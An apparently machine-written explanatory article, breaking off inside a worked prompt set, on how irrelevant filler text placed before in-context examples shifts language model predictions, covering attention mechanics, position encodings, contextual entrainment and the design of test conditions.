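# Positional bias from irrelevant text placed before in-context examples in language models

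## What the test asks, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text. The text a user or a piece of software supplies is the prompt, and the model's answer can depend on everything in the prompt, including parts that have nothing to do with the task. Researchers study this dependence by putting irrelevant text at the start of a prompt, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the answer changes. A small version of the test looks like this:

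```
vorpel datch miruno skeb tallifor grune osk pelvandy brith
(and so on, for a paragraph)

Review: The plot drags and nobody on screen seems awake.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect last scene.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I left after forty minutes.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Her best performance in years.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Slow to start, but I was glad I stayed.
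Sentiment:
```

The nonsense paragraph is the leading text, and the pseudo-words in it are filler. Experimenters also use random tokens, essays or blank space as filler. The four labelled reviews are the in-context examples. The unlabelled review is the test question, and only the word the model writes after it counts towards the score.

For the task, deleting the first paragraph should not change the label the model predicts for the fifth review. The pseudo-words carry no information about films, the four examples still show what the labels mean, and the fifth review is the same. A model trained to predict ordinary text might have some reason to be slightly less confident when the gibberish is present, since the labels on a page that opens that way may well be less reliable. A change of label is harder to justify, because nothing in the gibberish favours one label over the other.

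### From tokens to an answer

The model splits a prompt into tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word, and gives each one a position number counted from the start. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

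Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the sampling temperature, which the person running the model chooses. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the tokens with the highest logits. Greedy decoding instead always takes the token with the highest logit.

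Classification fits this scheme without any additions. An example in Stanford University teaching slides performs sentiment analysis by giving the model the string 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:' and comparing how likely "positive" and "negative" are as the next word.

To see how leading text might affect such a comparison, take an invented example in which the clean prompt gives "positive" a logit of 2.0 and "negative" a logit of 1.0, and ignore all other tokens. At temperature 1, the chance of "positive" is about 73%. If the leading text lowers the logit of "positive" to 0.8, its chance falls to 45% and greedy decoding returns "negative" instead. A change in the answer to a test question when only the irrelevant text changes is called a prediction flip. If "positive" had started at 4.0, the same drop of 1.2 would have lowered its chance from 95% to 86%, and greedy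 decoding would still have returned "positive". Flips are therefore most likely on questions that were close to begin with, and a real effect on a clear-cut question may not change the label. Random sampling makes flips harder to attribute to the leading text, because in the first case about 27 runs in 100 would return "negative" without it.

In-context examples guide a language model without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, defined the terms that researchers still use. A few-shot prompt contains solved examples, each an input with its completion, followed by one more input for the model to complete. A one-shot prompt has a single example and a description of the task, and a zero-shot prompt has only the description. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes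 few-shot examples as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs.

In a zero-shot prompt, leading text can disturb how the model processes the instruction and the question. In a few-shot prompt, it also comes before the examples from which the model must infer the task, such as whether to answer with one of two words or a number of stars. The examples might make the answer more stable, or the leading text might disturb how the model processes them too. Most of the direct experiments use questions without examples, so they cannot show which happens.

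### Three meanings of positional bias

Positional bias is a change in a model's output caused by where material appears in the prompt, when the content stays the same. Researchers use the term for several quite different experiments, so readers can easily mistake results from one for evidence about another.

Most of the literature is about where needed information appears in a long input. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who asks an assistant to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit and is more likely to get the right text if it is on the first or last pages. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave this pattern its name. The study took 2,655 questions from Google searches and put 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages before each, exactly one of which contained the answer. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8%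 of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last, so accuracy plotted against position forms a U. The model scored 56.1% with no passages, slightly better than when the right passage came tenth. The pattern varied between models. Claude-1.3's accuracy changed by only about four points across positions, and the smallest Llama-2 model did better only when the right passage was at the end.

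Those figures are now dated, and later work has found different patterns. *HELMET* (2024), a long-context benchmark, extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the key text was near the end of the input. On long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, also found a preference for late positions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training can reduce the dip in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked the Hunyuan-A13B base model through additional training on long documents and found that the model came to assign the right answer a higher probability when the key text was in the middle.

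The most recent comparison suggests that the drop in accuracy on problems placed mid-context has narrowed for some kinds of filler but has not disappeared. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed school mathematics problems either at the end of a long stretch of filler or in its middle. With about 64,000 tokens of solved problems as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% at the end to 8% in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100% to 68%, and three other newer models stayed within six points of their end-position scores. When the filler consisted of unanswered questions, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle. Zhang and colleagues used only 50 questions per condition, and they acknowledge that models surrounded by unanswered questions may be answering the wrong one.

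Other experiments change the order of examples or answer options. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, cite work from 2022 in which shuffling the examples changed accuracy by about 15% in either direction, and work from 2023 in which ChatGPT favoured labels that came earlier in a list. Their own experiment kept five examples in a fixed order and moved the whole block between four places, some before the user's question and one after it. On a news-classification task, up to 45.5% of a small Qwen model's answers changed relative to the usual placement. The effect on accuracy is less clear, because the paper gives the largest swing as 20% in one passage and 50 percentage points in another. Larger models were generally less affected. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a similar pattern for film reviews, where the position of altered examples among 32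 affected smaller models more. The task was easy, and the differences were sometimes small. With eight altered examples, moving them from random places to the middle changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 1.6 points and did not change the 70B version's.

The nonsense paragraph in the film-review prompt pushes the examples and the test question further from the start, without changing their order or putting anything between them. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, give the example of the words "smoking kills". These are the third and fourth words of "Kim said smoking kills" and the thirteenth and fourteenth of a longer sentence about what most adult Americans believed in the 1990s. The phrase means the same thing in both sentences, and a model that tracked only the distances between words would process it the same way in both. Displacement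 by leading text is the same kind of shift on a larger scale, caused by a whole paragraph instead of a few words.

The experiments on the middle dip overlap with displacement in one case. When Zhang and colleagues put a problem at the end of the filler, all the filler became leading text before a bare question. In the five models with a clean-prompt score, accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed within six points of that score. This is mildly reassuring about average accuracy, but the filler also consisted of mathematics problems, so it was hardly irrelevant, and no separate block of in-context examples followed it.

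### What leading text changes

Suppose the nonsense paragraph takes up 300 tokens, the four examples 120 and the test question 30. Adding the paragraph alters the prompt in several ways at once:

| | Clean prompt | With leading text |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the first example's first token | 1 | 301 |
| Total length in tokens | 150 | 450 |
| Examples' share of the prompt | 80% | 27% |
| Material at the very start | a film review | pseudo-words |
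| Extra tokens between examples and test question | 0 | 0 |

Every token after the paragraph has moved up by 300 positions, but the distances between those tokens are unchanged. An experimenter can make this change alone by renumbering the tokens without adding any text. Sinha and colleagues used this technique, a position shift, which they call a phase shift.

The prompt is also three times as long, so the model must pick out the same 150 useful tokens from among 450. This could matter regardless of the position numbers.

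The added words themselves may also affect the answer. Language models tend to give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even an irrelevant one, which is known as contextual entrainment. Pseudo-words contain little that could pass for a sentiment label, but an essay may contain the word "negative", which a model could copy as its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a related arrangement in mathematics, with filler on both sides of the question. Of the wrong answers from their five older models, 76% matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when the question came last. Some matches are coincidence, because many of the answers are small whole numbers.

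Finally, leading text moves the examples away from the start of the prompt, putting gibberish where the clean prompt has a film review. Models may give that opening position special weight. The researchers whose work MIT describes argue that these models are biased towards the beginning of the input, even when it is unimportant, because their design lets each token draw only on the tokens before it.

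The obvious measurement is the difference between two accuracies, one with the leading text and one without:

d = accuracy(leading text + examples + question) − accuracy(examples + question)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, d is −6 points, but that alone doesn't establish positional bias. Cobbina and Zhou count only changes that arise from where the examples are placed, with the content of the prompt fixed. Menschikov and colleagues likewise compare expected accuracy with the relevant passage in one position and in another. Adding a paragraph changes the prompt's content and length as well as the examples' positions. If the six-point loss exceeded what random sampling produces, it would show that the paragraph affected the answers, but the cause could be the longer prompt or the particular words. A difference of zero would also be inconclusive, because filler that happens to raise accuracy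 by five points would cancel a five-point loss from the position shift.

### Why evaluators care

Most benchmark scores come from clean prompts that contain only an instruction, perhaps some examples, and the question. Deployed systems often process much more text before they answer or act. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) give the examples of a coding agent that reads source files and execution logs before making a small edit, and a research agent that conditions on noisy web pages before answering. When they placed irrelevant text before bare questions, average accuracy often barely changed, but some individual answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. These changes matter for agents because one changed step can lead to an irreversible action or carry an error into later steps, even if average accuracy stays the same.

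Existing long-context benchmarks give evaluators limited help with this. Zhang, Huang and colleagues audited 11 of them and found none that controls task position, filler and length together for reasoning problems. They also checked the main results tables of four recent model releases and found no results for seven families of long-context benchmark. The developers reported coding and agent tasks instead. These tasks fill the prompt with logs and pages, so a high score is some evidence that a model copes with clutter. But to find out which steps would have come out differently on a clean prompt, an evaluator has to run the same question with and without the clutter.

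## How leading text can change an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, in which tokens affect one another through an operation called attention. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head computes three more vectors, called the query, key and value. It multiplies the token's query with the key of every token up to that point, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. A token "attends to" another when it gives that token weight. The layer then adds the average to the token's vector. After the last layer, the vector of the final token determines the logits for the next word.

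Each change that leading text makes to a prompt could alter the model's answer. These changes have different observable effects, so an experimenter can partly tell them apart.

### Position numbers

Attention scores contain very little information about word order, so designers add it separately. Older models, including GPT-3, learn one vector for each position and add it to the token's own vector. If every position number rises by k, the input for the i-th token becomes

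x_i = W[w_i] + P[i + k]

W[w_i] is the learned vector for the token w_i, and P[i + k] is the learned vector for its new position. In the film-review prompt, k is 300, so the first word of the first review receives P[301] instead of P[1]. Every other word in the examples and the test question also moves by 300 positions, so the same words get different input vectors.

How much this matters depends on training, because the formula doesn't require P[301] and P[302] to relate to each other as P[1] and P[2] do. Developers often pack several sentences into one training window, so a model can learn that a sentence may start anywhere. Sinha and colleagues still found that performance generally worsened, and was often erratic, when they shifted the positions. The table P also has a limited number of rows, so a long enough leading text would push the test question past the last one.

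Newer models mostly work differently. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes rotary position embeddings as the most common choice for the standard forms of attention. A rotary model adds nothing to the input vectors. It rotates the queries and keys instead, by angles that grow with position. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) sets out the calculation, which for a query u at position m and a key v at position n is

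score = (R(m) u) · (R(n) v) = u · (R(n − m) v)

R(m) is the rotation for position m. It splits the vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates that point by m times an angle fixed for that pair. For pair j, the angle is b^(−2j/d) radians, where d is the length of the vector and b is a constant such as 10,000. The first pair (j = 0) therefore rotates by one radian per token, while the last pairs hardly rotate.

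The only positional term on the right-hand side of the equation is the distance between the two tokens. For example, suppose a pair of dimensions turns 0.01 radians per position, the final token is at position 150, and a useful label is at position 30. The model rotates the query by 1.5 radians and the key by 0.3, a difference of 1.2. If both positions rise by 300, the rotations become 4.5 and 3.3, and the difference is still 1.2. A uniform shift therefore leaves every score in every layer unchanged, and the logits are the same apart from rounding. Sinha and colleagues left relative encodings out of their study for this reason.

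Real leading text does more than shift positions, because something always remains at position 1. Many models expect a special marker before the prompt, and it stays at the start when the pseudo-words are inserted after it. Its distance from the first review grows by 300, which changes the rotary scores between them. Sinha and colleagues saw a related effect in older models. Performance improved significantly when they kept the opening marker at position 1 and shifted only the sentence, giving position numbers such as 1, 102, 103 and so on. Unlike renumbering, inserting pseudo-words also adds tokens with their own keys and values, which every later token can attend to.

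Shifting every token's position number by the same amount, without adding text, tests whether position numbers alone can change an answer. If the shift changes the answers of a model with learned position embeddings, they can. A rotary model should return the same logits after the shift, so any effect of real leading text on its answers must have another cause.

### Attention share

A head's weights always add up to one, so added tokens must take some weight from the others. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share of the material that the model needs as

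a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(s_j))

where s is the score of the needed token and the sum runs over the scores s_j of all the other tokens. Because scores enter as exponentials, a few high-scoring tokens can outweigh thousands of low-scoring ones. Suppose that the needed token has a score of 8, so that exp(8) is about 2,981:

| Other tokens | Sum of their exponentials | Share left for the needed token |
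|---|---|---|
| 1,000 filler tokens at score 0 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 filler tokens at score 0 | 10,000 | 0.23 |
| 10 near-copies at score 7 | 10,966 | 0.21 |

Each near-copy takes as much weight as about 1,100 tokens of plain filler. If the 300 pseudo-words in the film-review prompt all scored 0, the needed token would keep a 0.91 share of the weight. In a less selective head, where the needed token scored only 4, the same pseudo-words would reduce its share to 0.15.

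A smaller share doesn't necessarily change the answer. Other heads may carry the same information, and clear-cut questions are hard to flip. Liu's measurements on small open models suggest that the share can fall somewhat with little effect, since a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did almost as well on a retrieval task until the share fell to about 0.35. Those prompts ended with a bare question and had no in-context examples.

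In a few-shot prompt, the labelled reviews are the text the model needs. If competition for attention changes the answer, replacing the pseudo-words with an equal number of tokens that resemble the reviews should do more damage than making the string of pseudo-words several times longer. With an open model, an experimenter can also check whether the heads that attend to the reviews in the clean prompt attend to them less after the leading text is added.

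### The start of the prompt

Language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model therefore processes the pseudo-words as if no examples followed, but the vectors it computes for the examples can depend on the pseudo-words. This means leading text can alter what the model extracts from an example before that information reaches the test question. It can also affect the test question directly.

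Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, averaged the attention scores of Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences and found that, above the bottom two layers, the heads attended heavily to the first token whatever it was. They call such tokens attention sinks. Their explanation is that a head has to distribute all its attention even when no earlier token is relevant. Every later token can attend to the first few, so during training the heads learn to put the unneeded attention there.

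Xiao and colleagues tested whether the meaning of these initial tokens matters. They ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, keeping only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 5,158. When the model kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content. Keeping one initial token was not always enough, as Llama-2-7B scored 11.88 with one and 9.59 with four. Xiao and colleagues suspect that this model came to rely on several initial tokens because its training texts had no consistent first token.

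The line-break result is reassuring because it suggests that if four line breaks can function in place of a book's opening words, pseudo-words can probably function in place of a film review's. But the evidence is indirect. Perplexity over a whole book could hide changes in the answers to individual questions, and the experiment had no in-context examples or test question.

A sink can also protect the other tokens from dilution. If the first token has a score of 10 and the needed token has a score of 8, as before, the needed token's share in the clean prompt is only 0.119, because the sink takes most of the weight. Adding 1,000 filler tokens at score 0 reduces that share to 0.115, a relative loss of 4%. Without the sink, the same filler reduced the needed token's share by a quarter.

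An experimenter can test whether an effect comes from the attention sink by keeping the original first few tokens at the front and inserting the filler after them. If the effect disappears, it probably came from replacing the opening tokens. If it persists, the rest of the filler is the more likely cause.

The theory described in the MIT article, that the causal mask favours early positions, comes from *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Wu and colleagues traced how much of each token's final vector originates at each position. In the second layer, a token attends to vectors that already contain material from earlier tokens, so the first token contributes both directly and through every token in between. They proved that, in a simplified transformer made only of attention layers, the first token's contribution approaches 100% as the number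 of layers grows.

Three tokens are enough to show the effect. Assume that each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. The third token's vector then draws on the three positions as follows:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 3, with half of each vector carried over unchanged | 45% | 25% | 30% |

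The last row brings the example closer to a real model by adding residual connections, which pass each token's vector on to the next layer and add the attention result to it. They are the main correction that *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) makes to the earlier theory. Deep pretrained models do not collapse onto the first token, partly because residual connections preserve the contribution of recent tokens. With these connections, even the toy example gives the middle token the least influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated the proportion carried over separately for each layer and compared the theory's predictions with the measured influence of each token in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average discrepancy fell from 0.62 under the attention-only theory to 0.09, although the new theory still leaves out some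 parts of the transformer.

Position encodings also favour recent tokens. Under simplifying assumptions, Wu and colleagues showed that rotary encoding makes attention within a layer fall off with distance, though only gradually. Adding layers had the opposite effect in their experiments, where small attention-only networks learned to label an item after seeing eight labelled items. Deeper networks favoured the earlier items more, even when the training data favoured no position. The task resembled a few-shot prompt, but without irrelevant text in front. The dip in the middle appeared only when the training data favoured both the first and last items, so the architecture alone did not explain it.

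For the film-review prompt, the theories suggest that the pseudo-words take over some of the influence the first review had when it was at the start. The test question stays at the end and keeps the advantage of being recent. But Herasimchyk and colleagues describe influence averaged over many texts, and a token can have influence without favouring either label. Blanking out the filler a few tokens at a time would test the role of position directly. If the effect depends on early position, blanking the first pseudo-words should move the logits more than blanking later ones, and the order of the pseudo-words should make little difference.

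### Repeated words

All of these routes could operate even when the filler is unrelated to the possible answers. Contextual entrainment, the boost to tokens already in the prompt, depends on which words the filler contains. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) named the effect and distinguished it from a better-known form of copying. In that form, a model that has seen A followed by B produces B when A appears again, whereas entrainment can boost B without a second A.

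Niu and colleagues put a short context in front of a factual question and compared the logits with those for the question alone. This makes the context a very short leading text before a bare question, with no in-context examples. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside?", they used four kinds of context:

- Related: a fact of the same type, such as bananas being white on the inside.
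- Irrelevant: a fact of another type, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada.
- Random: a single word, such as "Promotion".
- Counterfactual: a false statement of the same type, such as bananas being green on the inside.

The experiment measured the logits of the right answer, "orange", and of the distracting token from the context, which was "white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green". It covered 15 types of fact and five models: GPT-2 XL, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version.

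The distracting token's logit rose in all five models. Without context, distracting tokens typically had probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and adding context could multiply those probabilities by 10 to 100. In Llama-3.1-8B, an irrelevant sentence raised the average logit of the distracting token from 3.05 to 7.96 and its probability from about 0.008% to 0.25%. Even a single random word raised its own logit by 4.01. The rise does not require meaningful text, but meaning affects its size, since false statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

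Irrelevant text usually lowered the right answer's logit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit fell by 1.23 after an irrelevant sentence and by 1.17 after a random word. The answer's average probability fell only from 38% to about 35%, which suggests that the logits of many competing tokens fell too. The one exception was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where an irrelevant sentence raised the right answer's logit by 0.11, though a random word still lowered it by 0.95. Related contexts raised the logit in all five models, probably because they clarified what kind of answer was expected. For example, Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football" when it had no context, but with "Spanish" after a sentence about Russian.

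Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. For each type of fact, they trained on-off switches for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B to restore the right answer's lead while switching off as few heads as possible. They identified between 30 and 110 heads, or roughly 3 to 10%, including 36 for questions about capital cities. On those questions, a distracting context had moved the wrong city from an average rank of 1,757th among possible next tokens to 38th, and switching off the 36 heads moved it back to 1,290th. The model could still learn from examples, with accuracy falling by at most three percentage points on tests of spelling correction and translation with one to five examples. Entrainment therefore seems largely separable from the use of in-context examples, at least in this model.

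The search chose different heads for each type of fact, but that doesn't necessarily mean each type relies on a different mechanism. When Niu and colleagues repeated the search five times on capital cities alone, any two runs shared only 32 to 55% of the heads that either had found. Their conclusion that the heads are specific to the task therefore looks too strong. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, ran a similar search in Llama-3.1-8B over 19 types of relation. A single set of 80 heads, found by searching all the types together, counteracted the distraction slightly better on average than sets found for one type. Heads also transferred better between related types than between unrelated ones, so some specialisation remains.

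More recent models show the effect too. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) studied 26 models from seven families and measured how much the presence of a whole sentence in the context raises the chance that a model repeats it. The effect was weaker in larger models. Niu and colleagues had seen no difference by size, but none of their five models had more than 13 billion parameters. In the models where Liu and Chu searched for the attention heads responsible, switching off 2 to 4% of all heads reduced the effect.

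Suppose the leading text in the film-review prompt is an essay that contains the word "positive", and the review's correct label is "negative". If "negative" starts with a logit of 2.0 and "positive" with 1.0, the chance of "positive" is 27%. If the logit for "positive" then rose by 4.92, as Niu and colleagues measured for irrelevant sentences, the model would answer "positive" almost every time. That figure is probably too high for a label, because it comes from words that were very unlikely to begin with. When they asked about the colours of fruit, the distracting colour was already a plausible answer, and its logit rose by only 0.58 in one set of questions and 1.23 in another. A rise of 0.58 would take "positive" to 40% and leave the greedy answer unchanged, while a rise of 1.23 would take it to 56% and make it the greedy answer. A high starting point doesn't guarantee a small rise, though,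 since the names of continents also started high and still gained 3.74.

The in-context examples further complicate the estimate because they contain "positive" and "negative" twice each and are much closer to the test question than the essay is. They may already have given both labels most of their boost, leaving the essay little to add. The experiments that place a single context before a question cannot settle this because they include no in-context examples.

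Entrainment is easier to recognise than the other routes because it favours a particular label. Suppose that half the reviews are positive and half negative, that without the essay the correct label's logit is always 1.0 higher than the other label's, and that the essay raises the logit of "positive" by 0.58. The chance of a correct answer rises from 73% to 83% on the positive reviews and falls from 73% to 60% on the negative ones. Average accuracy falls by about 1.5 percentage points, but the proportion of "positive" answers rises from 50% to 61%. If the experimenter replaces the word "positive" in the essay with "negative", the proportion should fall to about 39%.

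## Building the test prompts

The test prompts must differ only in the irrelevant text. The experimenter therefore has to choose that text, its length, its position in the prompt and how to join it to the rest of the prompt before the first run.

### Choosing the filler

Every filler makes the prompt longer, but each kind also adds something besides length:

| Filler | How to make it | What it adds besides length |
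|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-words | Join random strings of 3 to 8 letters | Unfamiliar spellings, and sometimes fragments of real words |
| Random tokens | Draw from a tokenizer's vocabulary | Real words, names, code and several languages |
| Whitespace | Repeat spaces or line breaks | A long run of near-identical tokens, probably rare in training text |
| One repeated sentence | Copy a bland sentence many times | Grammar, a little meaning and heavy repetition |
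| Essays or web pages | Take text from a public collection | Topics, opinions, instructions and possible label words |

Pseudo-words are the best default because they look like text but contain almost no facts or familiar words. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used them as the main filler in *The Illusion of Robustness*, and their recipe is easy to repeat:

1. Generate strings of 3 to 8 random lowercase letters.
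2. Discard any string that is too common in English. Their cutoff was 1.5 on the Zipf scale, or about 32 occurrences per billion words.
3. Continue until the vocabulary holds 10,000 strings.
4. Draw strings from it at random and join them with spaces until the filler reaches the planned number of tokens.

A frequency cutoff lets rare words through, so it helps to check the strings against a dictionary too. This check matters most for nonsense made up by hand. The film-review prompt contained "brith", a variant spelling of "bris", the Jewish circumcision ceremony. Pronounceable strings can also sound like real words. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026), a study of small models trained on speech sounds, rejected pseudo-words that matched a real word in either spelling or pronunciation, and drew replacements to keep the numbers equal. In one category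 the pronunciation check caught 3,244 candidates, more than the 2,000 pairs the study kept.

Experimenters should measure filler in tokens rather than characters, because pseudo-words split into many tokens. In Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's experiment, 10,000 tokens of filler came to about 21,000 characters, with roughly three tokens per pseudo-word. English prose usually has about four characters per token, so an essay with the same number of characters would have only about half as many tokens.

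Random tokens can include meaningful words and even the task's labels. The sample that Zhang, Koyejo and Yang print includes "Bolsonaro", "Vegetable" and pieces of program code. If a vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, any particular one has about a 5% chance of appearing in 10,000 draws. A label such as "positive" may have several versions, with and without a capital letter or a leading space, which would make it more likely that at least one appears.

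Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used whitespace as filler in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* because it carries so little information, but Liu found that it can lower accuracy more than words do. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same length of whitespace. The drop with whitespace did not appear at 2,048 tokens. Liu tested only one small model here and put the filler between the question and its answer options, not before the prompt's content. Still, the result suggests that a loss measured only with whitespace is weak evidence that length caused it.

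In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) repeated a short irrelevant passage that begins "The grass is green. The sky is blue." They attached seven copies to every item in a list that a model had to classify and count. This more than doubled the average item length, from about 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates stayed broadly similar. Moving the passage to the beginning, middle or end of each item also made little difference. The items were inputs to process, not solved examples, so the result may not carry over to few-shot prompts. The experimenters also enclosed the passage in markers labelling it irrelevant, which may have made it easier to ignore.

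Essays and web pages are closer to what deployed systems process, but they need the most screening. Three kinds of content can affect the answer for reasons that have nothing to do with position:

- Label words, including capitalised forms and close relatives such as "positively", can raise the probability of one answer through contextual entrainment.
- Instructions may change the task. A web page that tells its readers to answer in full sentences could make a model stop giving one-word labels.
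- Text in the format of the examples can act as extra examples, particularly if it contains labels.

The evidence on whether the filler's format matters is mixed. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used earlier questions and answers from the same dataset as filler instead of pseudo-words, gpt-5.4 was less stable than with any other filler they tried on it. They suggest this happened because the filler resembled the task. In Liu's retrieval task, where a model had to find a code in the prompt, text that shared the format mattered much less than text that contradicted the answer. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was between 97% and 100% when the surrounding statements used the same wording but concerned other codes. It fell to between 25% and 52% when at least one statement gave a conflicting value for the code in question. Until an experiment places filler in the examples' format before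 in-context examples, that filler should be tested as a separate condition.

Pseudo-words should not be the only filler, however. Of the four kinds of filler Zhang, Koyejo and Yang compared, pseudo-words caused the highest worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but the lowest on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The effects on individual questions were only moderately correlated between fillers, at 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. A second filler of screened web text would show whether a result depends on the filler being gibberish.

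### Length and placement

Filler lengths of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens cover a wide range with four settings. Equal steps of 2,500 tokens would miss effects that appear at shorter lengths. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found measurable instability with just 10 tokens, or about three pseudo-words. Worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens in gpt-5.4 but levelled off after 100 in gpt-5.5. The affected questions also changed with length. In gpt-5.4, the correlation between the effects of 10 and 100 tokens was 0.59, compared with 0.08 between 10 and 10,000. A test at one length is therefore a poor guide to which questions will change at another. To keep the content comparable, the shorter fillers can be the opening tokens of the longest one.

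The filler, examples, question and answer must all fit inside the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process. A window of 8,192 tokens is too small for the longest setting. Some software shortens long prompts without warning. Cutting from the front removes filler, so the experiment tests a shorter length than intended, and cutting from the end may remove the question. The experimenter can catch both errors by checking the token count of the final prompt and confirming that its first and last words are still there.

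Chat models divide a prompt into messages, usually a system message with general instructions followed by user messages. Filler in the system message sits where instructions normally go, so putting it there is a different test from putting it in a user message. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put their filler in a separate user message between the system message and the question, where it resembles an earlier part of a conversation. This also adds the hidden markers that separate messages, so with a 10-token filler, the extra message itself could account for part of the effect. Putting the filler in the same message as the examples avoids this problem and is the simplest choice unless the experimenter wants to imitate a conversation.

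A blank line or a line break is enough to separate the filler from the examples, as long as every condition uses the same one. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang cite earlier work in which a single trailing space could change a model's answer. Introducing the filler with a phrase such as "Here is some background" is riskier. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that the same irrelevant text usually changed more answers when the prompt presented it as possibly related to the image. A warning to ignore the filler would also change the test, which would then measure how well the model follows the warning.

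### The conditions

The core design has two parts that never change, the in-context examples (E) and the test question (Q), and one that moves, the filler (F). The order of the letters gives the order of the prompt:

| Place of the filler | With examples | Examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | EQ | Q |
| Before the examples | FEQ | FQ |
| Between the examples and the question | EFQ | FQ |
| After the question | EQF | QF |

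The table has eight cells but only seven different prompts, because the filler-before and filler-after prompts are both FQ when there are no examples.

The three prompts with both examples and filler contain the same words and have the same length, so any difference between their scores must come from the arrangement. EFQ puts the filler between the examples and the question, which are adjacent in FEQ. If EFQ scores lower than FEQ, the cause could be that gap rather than any benefit of having filler at the start. Masked filler and position shifts can help separate these causes, but they require more control over the model than ordinary prompts do.

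Du and colleagues made a related comparison on two older open models, without in-context examples. They split each problem into a description and a final question and added up to 30,000 spaces. When the spaces came between the two parts, the performance losses included 48% for a Llama model on adding variables and 30% for a Mistral model on school mathematics. When the spaces came before both parts, the largest losses were 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. So filler can reduce performance even when it doesn't separate the parts of a problem, although whitespace may be unusually harmful.

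Removing the examples also shortens the prompt and takes away information about the answer format and what the labels mean. A middle step could use a control from *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, which replaced the inputs of some or all examples with neutral factual statements but kept the prompt format and the set of possible labels. In the film-review prompt, "Water boils at 100 degrees" could replace a review. If such examples protect the answer from leading text as well as real ones do, the protection probably comes from the format rather than from what the reviews show about sentiment.

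### A worked prompt set

The following set has two examples and one very short filler. Lines that begin with # name the conditions and are not part of the prompts.

```
# Q
Review: Slow to start, but I was glad I stayed.
Sentiment (positive or negative):

# FQ
vorpel datch miruno skeb tallifor grune osk pelvandy
Review: Slow to start, but I was glad I stayed.
Sentiment (positive or negative):

# QF
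Review: Slow to start, but I was glad I stayed.
vorpel datch miruno skeb tallifor grune osk pelvandy
Sentiment (positive or negative):

# EQ
Review: The plot drags and nobody on screen seems awake.
Sentiment (positive or negative): negative
Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect last scene.
Sentiment (positive or negative): positive
Review: Slow to start, but I was glad I stayed.
Sentiment (positive or negative):

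# FEQ
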